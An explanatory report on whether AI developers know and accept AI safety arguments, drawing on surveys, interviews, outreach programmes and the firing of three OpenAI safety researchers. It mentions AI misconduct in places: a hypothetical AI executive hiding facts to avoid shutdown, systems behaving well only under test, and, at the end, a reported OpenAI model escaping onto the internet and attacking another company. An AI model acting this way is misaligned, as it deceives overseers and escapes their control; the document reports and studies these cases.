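In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. When the news came out on 1 October, the company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. A week later, the three published their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found a "breach of trust" and the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

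Each of the three gave a different account. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluation group that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said managers told him, but never in writing, that the company was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

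Wang said OpenAI accused her of getting into an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She said she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes as it works. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

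The three also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about concerns over monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They wrote that the article had harmed their work.

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations of its information-handling rules. It did not give specifics or link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. Employers often keep the details of dismissals private, sometimes for good legal reasons, so the lack of specifics doesn't show that OpenAI has no case. The researchers gave a more detailed account, but they have their reputations to protect and chose which details to include. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell which side is right.

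All three had signed "Pacing the Frontier", but this is a poor explanation for their dismissal, because OpenAI endorsed it and, by Korbak and colleagues' count, 394 of the company's employees signed it.

The effect on other employees depends more on what they think could happen to them than on who is right. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal last month can now get people fired, everyone at OpenAI has to guess what is allowed. A developer newly persuaded by the safety argument might reasonably keep quiet until she knows. If OpenAI is right, its rules already prohibited what the three did, and it could calm its employees by publishing the clear rules the three asked for on what employees may tell outside evaluators.

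They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR or sharply cut outside auditors' access. On 12 September, Altman had publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Keeping that promise would strengthen OpenAI's claim that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety, while cutting METR off would strengthen the researchers' account.

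In a similar earlier case, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said, as thezvi reported in *OpenAI #8*, that he had removed the sensitive parts of a document about safety and security and then shared it with outside researchers for feedback. OpenAI disputed that his safety concerns had led to his dismissal. Such disputes will probably recur even if everyone acts in good faith, because safety researchers often need to consult outsiders and companies have real secrets to protect.

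### Whether scarce staff can bargain

The main reply to this pessimism is that AI companies depend on a few people who are hard to replace. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within days. One of thezvi's readers said the letter worked because it put pressure on management.

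The employees had several advantages that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" lacked. Nearly all of them took part, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and they had one demand, which the board could grant in an afternoon. They also had a lot of money at stake in the company's success. Threatening to leave over safety would require many of them to act against their financial interests, and the company couldn't deliver an industry-wide slowdown by itself.

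"Pacing the Frontier" addressed its request to the government and put no such pressure on employers. Its signatories didn't threaten to do anything if the government refused. The same reader doubted that this would work, comparing the signatories to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons but had little influence, despite having built them. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, called such letters very useful because they give officials cover to act.

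Developers could still change the companies' payoffs. In the table, racing gains a company 20 whatever its rival does. If racing also caused a walkout that reduced its payoff by 25, the company would do better to slow down. The walkout would act like a fine, without any new law. Developers would need to do this at both companies, though, because a walkout at only one would mostly help the other. Developers at several companies could solve this by pledging to refuse certain work once enough people at rival companies had promised the same. A few dozen people who were very hard to replace might matter more to such a pledge than a thousand who were not.

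Developers can bargain for smaller things without rivals' cooperation. Written rules for talking to outside evaluators, protection for people who raise concerns, and a fixed share of compute for alignment would all cost a company much less than a slowdown. Competition for staff may even help. OpenAI lost Leike, one of its leading alignment researchers, to Anthropic, and a company that expects to lose more people like him has a commercial reason to keep its promises to them.

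This bargaining power may not last. Joseph wrote that Anthropic's models do more of the pretraining work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, wrote that he no longer writes code and just gives Claude high-level instructions. thezvi expects employees of AI companies to lose their leverage, and urges them to organize and speak up soon. If they wait until AI research is fully automated to refuse to do it, their employers may no longer need them.

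## What developers know of the arguments, and whether hearing them changes belief

The four views lead to different expectations about what developers know and how they respond when someone explains the arguments to them:

| View | Who has heard the arguments | Reasons unconvinced developers give | What a conversation or reading should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers are absorbed in capability work | Many know the topic, few know the arguments | Vague ones, or lack of time | Very little during a project, more between projects |
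| They have weighed the arguments and rejected them | Most know the arguments | Doubts about particular premises | Very little, unless it brings new evidence |
| They will listen to arguments in their own terms | Few have heard a version they respect | Complaints about speculation, hype or the speaker | Change beliefs, if the case is technical and well made |
| Competition and employers decide | Many know the arguments and accept them | Somebody else would do the work | Perhaps change beliefs, but not what companies build |

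Some of these predictions overlap. If reading an argument changes nobody's mind, the readers may have been too absorbed in their work to take it in, or they may have considered and rejected it long ago. People's reasons are therefore often more informative than whether they change their minds. None of the studies below was designed to compare the four views, and most included far more academics than company staff.

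### What Field's respondents had heard of

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) measured familiarity with the arguments most directly. Field emailed a survey to about 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. 111 responded, including 73 academics, 18 people in industry and 10 safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey.

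Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. These are the shares who had never heard of an idea or had only heard of it:

| Idea | Never heard of it or only heard of it |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser) | 77% |
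| Machine learning algorithms | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Markov random fields (a kind of statistical model) | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization (fitting a model by reducing its errors on training data) | 43% |

Field found that 21% knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and another 16% knew a little about it. Field mistakenly writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it.

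Even the correct figure may exaggerate how unfamiliar developers are with the idea, because people can work with an idea without knowing its name. About half the respondents (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems, so some of them accepted roughly what the term describes without knowing the term. And 43% were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization, although training a model usually involves it.

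Still, these answers fit poorly with the view that most developers have studied the safety arguments and found them flawed. A third of the respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem, which is where the basic argument starts. The answers fit better with absorption or poor communication, but they don't distinguish between the two, because a developer who has ignored ten good explanations would tick the same box as one who has never received any.

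### What they believed

Most of Field's respondents (77%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. But 43% of respondents also agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35% that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, so the first two results don't prove that developers already side with outreach groups.

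If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% of them thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that the risks are overstated. These views are consistent, because campaigners can exaggerate a real danger. But someone can agree that researchers should be concerned without believing the basic safety argument, since "catastrophic risks" can include harm that people might do with AI. One respondent wrote that the most pressing risk was evil corporations using AI unethically, not evil AI destroying humanity.

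The industry sample is too small to support strong conclusions. Field's averages for industry staff on these statements are all exact multiples of 1/14, so apparently only 14 of the 18 answered. On a five-point scale, they agreed more than any other group that the risks are overstated (3.57, against 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers). They also disagreed more strongly than any other group that safety work wastes time. Field reports that 36% of industry respondents wanted AGI as fast as possible, which is five people.

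### Whether knowing more makes people worry

People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. With 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.40 to −0.05. The correlation was weaker (−0.10) for familiarity with the alignment problem, which far more people knew about.

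Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it, which would make explaining the basics an excellent use of outreach money. But the correlation is weak support for this, partly because the sample includes safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and are much more worried than everyone else. Field's chart shows that they are far more familiar with the safety concepts but gives no exact scores. If they were two points ahead of the others on the five-point familiarity scale, that alone would produce a correlation of nearly −0.2, even if knowing more made no difference to how worried ordinary developers were.

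A more striking comparison has the same problem. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. That 15% is only three or four people, and the group familiar with scalable oversight presumably includes most of the safety researchers.

Concern may also come before familiarity. A developer who starts to worry about AI will read about it and pick up the terms, while one who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found a similar pattern in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, where those who had thought more about human-level AI were more likely to put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or higher, and to want society to invest more in safety research. They may have become worried by thinking about the subject, or started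 thinking about it because they were already worried.

To find out which comes first, someone has to give the arguments to randomly chosen people and see what happens. Field tried this too.

### The reading experiment

Partway through Field's survey, respondents read one of four short texts, which the software assigned at random:

- an excerpt in which Stuart Russell summarizes the fear that AI systems will pursue the wrong goals
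- part of Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes dramatic AI progress in the near future
- a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which served as the control because it mentions neither AGI nor extinction

Readers rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but the change could have been due to chance. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, which fits the preference for established AI researchers found in Gates and Burns's pilot. Finding a text convincing apparently did little to change their answers.

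This is weaker evidence against outreach than it sounds, because the experiment was too small to detect most effects that would matter. Only 87 people got past the reading, so each text had about 22 readers. If the changes in people's answers had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, comparing one text with the control would reliably detect only effects of about 0.6 points or more, the result if six readers in ten moved a full point towards concern. Moving one reader in five by a full point would be a great success for a text that takes less than five minutes to read. Under the same assumption, the experiment would miss that effect about five times out of six, and would need around 190 readers per text to detect it reliably.

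People also like to be consistent, and someone who has just rated nine statements may repeat those ratings out of habit. Having half the respondents rate the statements only after the reading would reduce this problem. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether a small change lasts or grows. Field acknowledges that the experiment didn't look for lasting changes.

Some respondents had clearly paid attention to what they read. When asked what was least plausible, one doubted a premise, complaining of naive extrapolation from a graph and pointing out that Moore's law, taken far enough, would require impossibly small transistors. Another wrote that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events," which could be a rejection of the argument or of its style. It would take a conversation with the respondent to find out which.

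### Ninety-seven conversations

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 researchers, 92 of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. About two-thirds were academics, many of them PhD students. Of those interviewed, 76% had heard of AI safety in some sense, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

Gates asked them to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximize profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Gates then asked whether a highly intelligent system would fail to do exactly what its designers intended, and whether that would be dangerous. Next, Gates supposed that this executive's plans kept failing because people shut it down, and that it started leaving awkward facts out of its memos to them. Gates asked whether such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off, which is a version of instrumental convergence.

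Each argument was accepted by 55 people at some point in the conversation, a generous count because it includes those who called the argument valid and later changed their minds. At least 18 people called the alignment argument valid at one point and invalid at another. They were evidently working out what they thought as they talked, which we wouldn't expect of people who had settled the matter years earlier.

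Of the 57 or so who had never heard of alignment, 30 (about 53%) accepted the argument for it as reasonable when it was explained to them, compared with about 64% of those who had heard of it. Earlier exposure therefore went with only slightly more agreement. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that developers can't take the arguments in. But the interviews removed one of the main obstacles to listening, because the researchers had set aside time from their work to talk about the future of AI.

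The people who rejected the alignment argument gave reasons such as these:

- Developers will solve these problems in the normal course of building AI.
- People have alignment problems too, so the danger from AI may be no worse.
- Testing will catch failures before anyone releases a system.
- Designers won't give systems objectives that cause trouble.
- Alignment doesn't need to be perfect.

The most common replies to the second argument were that nobody would design a system to have such incentives, and that people or other AI systems would supervise it. Seventeen interviewees said they worried more about misuse, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

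These are real objections, not the vague remarks that the absorption view predicts. But several read more like first reactions than conclusions. The safety argument is that designers may produce bad incentives without meaning to, so saying that they wouldn't choose such incentives doesn't answer it. Testing is a better answer, but it fails if a system behaves well only when it detects a test. An interviewee who had considered the argument before would probably have known these replies and responded to them. Many of these developers seem to fall between two of the views, because they could reason about the argument well but had not spent much time on it.

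### Why they didn't want to work on alignment

Gates also asked some interviewees whether they would work on alignment, and 55 gave some kind of answer. Thirteen were potentially interested, but almost all of them said they needed to learn more first, or wanted a more specific research question or some incentive. Thirty said no at some point. They had other research priorities, interests and skills, or didn't consider the problem theirs to address. Some wanted to see examples of the danger in current systems, and others felt they were too far from the forefront of AI to contribute.

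Many interviewees also assumed that AI companies, governments or society in general had safeguards in place or would develop them in time. This is one of the more useful findings for outreach, because the assumption is a factual belief that evidence could change. Someone who holds it may have listened to the safety argument and accepted it, and still see no reason to act. A speaker could tell her how many people work on the problem and how much money they have, without discussing superintelligence.

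"Other research priorities" is harder to interpret. It could reflect absorption in capability work, or the view Baum attributes to intellectualists, that the effects of AI are someone else's responsibility. It could equally be a sensible judgment about where a computer vision researcher is most useful.

The reasons should be read with some caution because Gates tended to skip this question with people who thought AGI would never happen or who rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them. Many of the people most likely to say no are therefore missing. Gates also asked the question more often in later interviews. Thirteen of the 55 people asked were interested, about 24%, but if nobody else would have been, the share among all 97 was 13%. One person did most of the transcript coding and Gates didn't double-check all of it, so small differences between the objections mean little.

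### What lasted

About five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it caused them to take new action at work.

The email went to every interviewee except 11 who had already agreed to share their transcripts, so selective questioning isn't a problem for these two figures. Of all 97 interviewees, 43% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 12% reported a new action, even if everyone else is counted as unaffected. Those would be remarkable results for one conversation with a stranger.

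These results are entirely self-reported, though, and people were answering a yes-or-no question from an interviewer who had been friendly to them. There was no comparison group, so some of them might have changed their views that spring anyway. A "lasting effect" could also mean becoming either more or less convinced. People who had never accepted the alignment argument were more likely to report one (about 60%) than people who had (45%). The doubters may have come to accept the argument after more thought, or they may have become surer of their doubts.

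The new actions are even harder to interpret. None of the 11 interested people who answered the question about new action reported taking any. All 12 people who did report a new action had either turned down alignment research or not answered the question about it. If everyone had the same 15% chance of taking a new action, a group of 11 would report none about one time in six, so this may be luck. But it is a reason not to treat expressed interest as a sign of what someone will do. "New action" could also mean anything from reading a paper to changing projects.

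Accepting the arguments didn't clearly lead to action either. Among those who accepted the alignment argument, 19% reported a new action, compared with about 9% of the others. For the argument about avoiding shutdown, the pattern was reversed: 11% of those who accepted it reported a new action, compared with about 19% of the others. Only 12 people reported a new action, so neither difference is strong evidence.

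Gates's interviews are still the best evidence that talking to developers can change what they believe, and their results are much more encouraging than those of Field's experiment. The two don't really conflict, because Gates explained the arguments one on one and answered objections, whereas Field's participants read a text for a few minutes with no one to respond to them. The questions may also explain part of the gap, since people may find it easier to tell an interviewer that a conversation affected them than to change a rating they gave ten minutes earlier. A good follow-up study would interview a randomly chosen half of a group of developers and ask the whole group the same questions six months later.

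### When both sides have to listen

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects in which people who disagreed about AI risk had to engage with each other's arguments. Most participants weren't developers, which makes them a useful comparison.

The larger one was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, it brought together 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 89 experts. They forecast several kinds of catastrophic risk and went through four stages of deliberation. The organizers offered prizes for accuracy and encouraged participants to persuade each other. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the two groups were supposed to converge on good predictions but didn't.

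In the second project, 22 people focused on AI. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially towards the other, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

So people can consider the arguments carefully for weeks or months and still not believe them. The skeptical superforecasters weren't rushing to finish an AI model, and few can have had careers that depended on capability work. If they stayed unconvinced, absorption in work and self-interest can't be the only reasons developers are unconvinced. This is some of the best support for the view that people reject the arguments on their merits, or at least because of how they judge evidence in general.

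But the organizers of the second project chose its skeptics because they disagreed with the argument. Such a group will naturally include many people who had already heard it and found it unconvincing, so the result doesn't show how a typical developer would respond. Gates's interviewees, many of whom were new to alignment, are a better guide to that.

Participants in the second project also looked for the questions that would change their minds the most and whose answers would be known by 2030. They expected the answer to one of the best of these to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. This figure is an average over the possible answers, so a surprising one could change their views much more. Still, the two sides evidently disagreed about more than what will happen in the next few years.

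The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions and found that superforecasters and experts had performed about equally well overall. A developer therefore can't settle the matter by deferring to whichever group has the better record.

### What larger surveys add

Larger surveys show what AI researchers believe, but not whether an argument led them to believe it. In October 2023, AI Impacts emailed researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15%) responded. In answers to one question, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high estimates.

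Those figures come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which also reports that people who came to an event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event started. Because such audiences are self-selected, organizers who judge general opinion by them will think the argument is far more widely accepted than it is.

The 2023 results are now mainly of historical interest. Katja Grace, who directs the survey at AI Impacts, also ran versions in 2016, 2022 and 2024, as she explains in the organization's *FAQ*.

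*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London, seems to give a completely different picture. The team analyzed answers collected in June and July 2024 from 4,260 researchers who had recently published AI papers. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only about 3% named existential risk, well behind malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, adds that the share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry.

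The two surveys' results are compatible because their questions differed. A researcher may think there is a 5% chance that AI will end civilization and still worry most about misinformation, which she can already see. We can't tell from either answer whether she has understood the safety argument.

The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Another 4% named alignment and control, 2% advanced AI, 1.6% unspecified safety problems and 1% people losing their agency to AI. Adding these to existential risk gives 12% at most, since an answer could go into more than one category and some of these answers weren't about catastrophe. So between 3% and 12% of researchers worried most about something close to the basic safety argument. At 12% it would be the most common worry on the list, though the other worries haven't been grouped in the same way.

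Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who answered the AI Impacts survey, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he regretted taking part because the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without explaining how it could happen. Grace replied that it is important to know what most researchers think. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special access to the future and hides how uncertain they are. That is a reasonable complaint, but asking for a single greatest worry also hides differences, since it can't distinguish a researcher who dismisses extinction from one who ranks it second.

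Both surveys could also have missed the people who matter most here. O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate, which counts everyone who began the survey. They analyzed answers from 4.3% of the people they emailed, and 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organizations. Respondents in "industry" could work for a bank or a hospital supplier rather than a company building the most capable models.

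The more useful result for outreach may be that attitudes to AI varied with expectations about AGI. In the London survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), but also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Convincing a developer that AGI is coming could therefore make her more eager to build it as well as more worried.

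O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought existing machine learning methods could produce it. In Gates's interviews, people who thought AGI would never happen were more likely to reject the safety arguments, and Hobbhahn had the same impression of senior academics. Many developers may therefore have set the arguments aside because they doubted AGI would exist soon, not because they thought it would be safe. Progress since those surveys gives them a reason to reconsider, even if no one sends them better-written arguments.

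There are signs that some have. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favor slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This is a much stronger position than agreeing that researchers should be concerned. But researchers can want a slowdown because of jobs, misuse or the power of a few companies, so the figure doesn't show that more than half believe the basic safety argument. It also can't be compared with the 5% or the 3% to measure a trend, because the questions are too different.

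People inside the leading companies may be more worried than these surveys suggest. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reprinted his statement along with warnings from others at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher, then said he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

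If Coxon is right, many of the developers closest to the most capable systems have paid attention to the safety argument and come to believe it. He was well placed to hear what his colleagues said, but frightened people probably confide in other frightened people, and he gave no count. An anonymous survey of technical staff at one of these companies, with the questions and response rate published, would be much better evidence than his impression or Field's 14 industry respondents.

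## Whether changed beliefs change the work

If a safety argument changes a developer's priorities, the change should show in her time, her projects, her job or, if she is senior enough, her company's use of compute. All of these leave traces, such as papers, contracts and usage logs, but outsiders can see only some of them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from what people say. From most to least convincing, the evidence could take these forms:

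1. A developer or company gives up something valuable, such as a salary or a training run, because of the risk.
2. Public records show that people who heard the arguments changed projects or jobs more often than similar people who didn't.
3. People say, months later, what they have done differently.
4. People predict, just after a conversation, what they will do differently.
5. People choose what they would do in an imaginary situation.

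OpenAI twice stopped training some of its most advanced models in 2026, which was a real sacrifice, but nobody can trace those decisions to an argument someone heard. The most carefully controlled experiment on technical staff used hypothetical situations. The most useful evidence about outreach would be a comparison of the later careers of people who did and didn't hear the arguments, but nobody appears to have published one.

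### Arkose's calls

Vael Gates, who ran the 2022 interviews, later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that offered one-on-one calls to experienced machine learning professionals such as professors and research engineers. Arkose spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025, then closed for lack of money. In calls averaging 37 minutes, it introduced catastrophic risks from AI, connected safety research to the person's field, and discussed specific jobs, grants and training. Only 4% of the professionals had more than one call, but 114 set goals for Arkose to check on later.

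In its closing announcement, Arkose reported that 52% of the professionals gave feedback on their call, and that 78% of those said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. An earlier Arkose appeal for funds, written after nearly 300 calls, gave almost the same figures (52% and 79%). If the calls had no effect on people who didn't respond, they accelerated the involvement of about 41% of everyone who had one, roughly half the 78% reported.

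Most of the reported effects were small. After its first 161 calls, Arkose had answers from 86 people:

| Expected effect of the call | Share of respondents | People | Per 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months faster | 61.6% | 53 | 33 |
| 3 to 12 months faster | 13.9% | 12 | 7 |
| Significant change of trajectory | 3.5% | 3 | 2 |

These answers are people's predictions of how much the call would change their involvement. Arkose collected them immediately after the call, when people had just spent half an hour discussing next steps with someone encouraging. Months after Gates's interviews, only 15% of those who replied reported taking new action at work. The audiences and questions differed, but the gap is a reason to discount Arkose's 78%.

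"Up to 3 months faster" is also hard to interpret for someone who had no plan to work on safety, and so had no expected start date to bring forward. It makes sense for people who came to Arkose through a safety training programme or a careers service and were already moving into safety work. But 62% of Arkose's calls came from emailing researchers with papers at the main machine learning conferences, and Arkose judged that 46% of those people had known nothing about AI safety beforehand.

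Arkose considers it a great outcome to speed up a senior professional's involvement by one to three months. If we take the midpoint of each range, the 65 people who gave one of the first two answers expected to gain about 170 months in total, or roughly one month per call. That is a lot for a 37-minute conversation if "involvement" means full-time research, but very little if it means reading a few more papers. Arkose said that $200,000, on top of the money it had left, would pay for 300 to 800 more calls. That is at least $250 to $670 per call, and $13,000 to $36,000 for each person who expected a significant change of trajectory. If the calls caused those changes, this is cheap compared with employing a senior researcher.

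Arkose also sent people a short form six months after the call, and reported that respondents had taken "a variety of concrete actions". These reports are better evidence than the predictions because they describe what people say they have done. But "concrete actions" could cover anything from reading a grant announcement to applying for a safety job. When a reader asked about career changes and publications, Arkose said that its caution about privacy made it hard to share specific successes.

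Even perfect records of what people did afterwards wouldn't show how much Arkose's calls influenced them, because Arkose had no comparison group. Some of the people it spoke to would have moved towards safety anyway, especially those who asked for a call. The people who answered its emails were unusual too, since only 2.3% of the professionals it contacted replied, or 23 for every 1,000 emails. If all 23 had a call and reported effects at the same rates as everyone else, about nine would expect to get involved sooner. Perhaps one person for every 2,000 emails would expect a significant change of trajectory. The 977 who didn't reply may have rejected the subject or just deleted an unsolicited email, so their silence is weak evidence of what they believe.

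Arkose could have filled the gap by randomly asking half of its 311 professionals to wait a year for their call, then comparing the two groups' papers, jobs and grants. If 5% of those still waiting had moved into safety research, a trial of this size would probably have detected a rise to 15% among those who had a call, but would more likely than not have missed a rise to 10%. Randomly choosing whom to email would be much less informative, because so few people answer that any effect on them would barely change the group's average.

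Arkose's closure isn't evidence that the calls failed. Funders gave Arkose little or no feedback, and it guessed that they may have worried about bad outreach putting off senior researchers, the danger Byrnes described.

### Ethics messages to software developers

Experiments can give better evidence of cause and effect, but the closest ones tested ethics codes, not safety arguments. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 11 workplace dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as a lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was built on the code of ethics of the ACM, a professional association for computing, and saw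 a short version of the code. For each dilemma, participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, for students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly when it detected an inspection. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code were willing to write software that cheated a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't.

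With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a real effect. On any one dilemma, the professional sample was large enough to reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more. McNamara and colleagues also cite several earlier studies outside software in which people with a code of ethics made fewer unethical decisions, and others that found no effect.

The result is a fair reason to expect little from asking developers to sign a code, but a weak reason to expect little from explaining a safety argument such as instrumental convergence. A code mostly reminds people of duties they already accept, while a safety argument makes a claim about the world that may be new to them. Every participant also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared one ethical message with another. However, the participants had nothing to lose by picking the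 ethical option. A developer who refuses a real project may annoy her manager or lose her job, so a message that doesn't change answers on a questionnaire probably won't change much at work either.

A side result may matter more for outreach. After the dilemmas, participants could say whether any of the scenarios resembled a news story. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal was willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, and 40% of professionals were willing to write the software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that linking developers' decisions to well-known cases may influence those decisions more than a code of ethics does.

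That is plausible, but nobody randomly assigned students to know about the scandal. Students who follow the news may be more careful people. They may also have refused out of prudence, knowing how much cheating had cost Volkswagen, which had paid $30 billion by the time of the study. In the scandal itself, concern didn't lead to enough action. Some of the software engineers objected to management about the devices but did not take their concerns to the authorities.

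### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS tried a more forceful method, requiring every submission to include a statement of the work's broader impact. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers that year. They found "nonchalance" about the requirement, and researchers saw it as a "burden", although most had spent less than two hours on their statement. Researchers were also confused about how reviewers would assess the statements and wanted examples to follow.

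Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021) analyzed 300 of the statements in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. They looked at which consequences authors discussed (such as effects on privacy, jobs and the environment), how specific and certain the authors were, and what they recommended doing about possible harms. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) collected all 1,898 statements in a dataset and examined how engagement with the task varied by subject, country and type of institution.

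This research shows what authors were prepared to write, but not whether writing it affected their work. Authors wrote the statement when the project was finished and the deadline was close. An author who realized that her method would help with surveillance could mention it, but was unlikely to withdraw the paper. Her later work would be a better sign of changed priorities, and anyone could check for such changes by matching the 1,898 statements with the authors' later papers.

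The requirement covered every kind of social effect, so an author could satisfy it without considering catastrophe. Its timing matters more for outreach, because asking the same question in a grant application or at the start of a doctorate would reach researchers while they could still choose a different project.

### Counting papers, staff and compute

Another approach is to measure how much work goes into safety instead of relying on what developers say. If safety arguments were changing priorities throughout the field, safety should take up a growing share of AI papers and of AI companies' staff. But relabelling of the kind Hobbhahn saw among academics raises the number of safety papers without changing what anyone does. Counts of safety staff can also mislead because the companies are growing. For example, a hypothetical company that grows from 1,000 technical staff with 50 on safety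 to 3,000 with 100 on safety has doubled its safety team, but the share of staff working on safety has fallen from 5% to 3.3%.

Safety training programmes could also count how many of their graduates take safety jobs. But people usually apply to these programmes because they already want to work on safety, so a high number would be better evidence that the training is useful than that safety arguments persuade people.

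Compute is harder to relabel, and OpenAI has published one figure for it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company estimates that monitoring its models takes additional compute equal to roughly 20% of the compute used to run the monitored models. Monitoring's share of OpenAI's total compute is smaller. If running the monitored models hypothetically took 30% of the total, monitoring would take 6%.

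The monitoring also doesn't fulfil OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge, which was for alignment research, not for safeguards on its current models. It is nevertheless a large running cost, and OpenAI expanded it only after its agents had caused serious trouble.

### What OpenAI did after its own incidents

The Hugging Face attack became public in July 2026. According to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), an OpenAI model exploited an unknown vulnerability in the company's code, escaped onto the open internet and attacked another company. The same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures that occurred while staff used a model trained for long tasks. The company's tests had missed these kinds of failure, so it paused access and built new tests.

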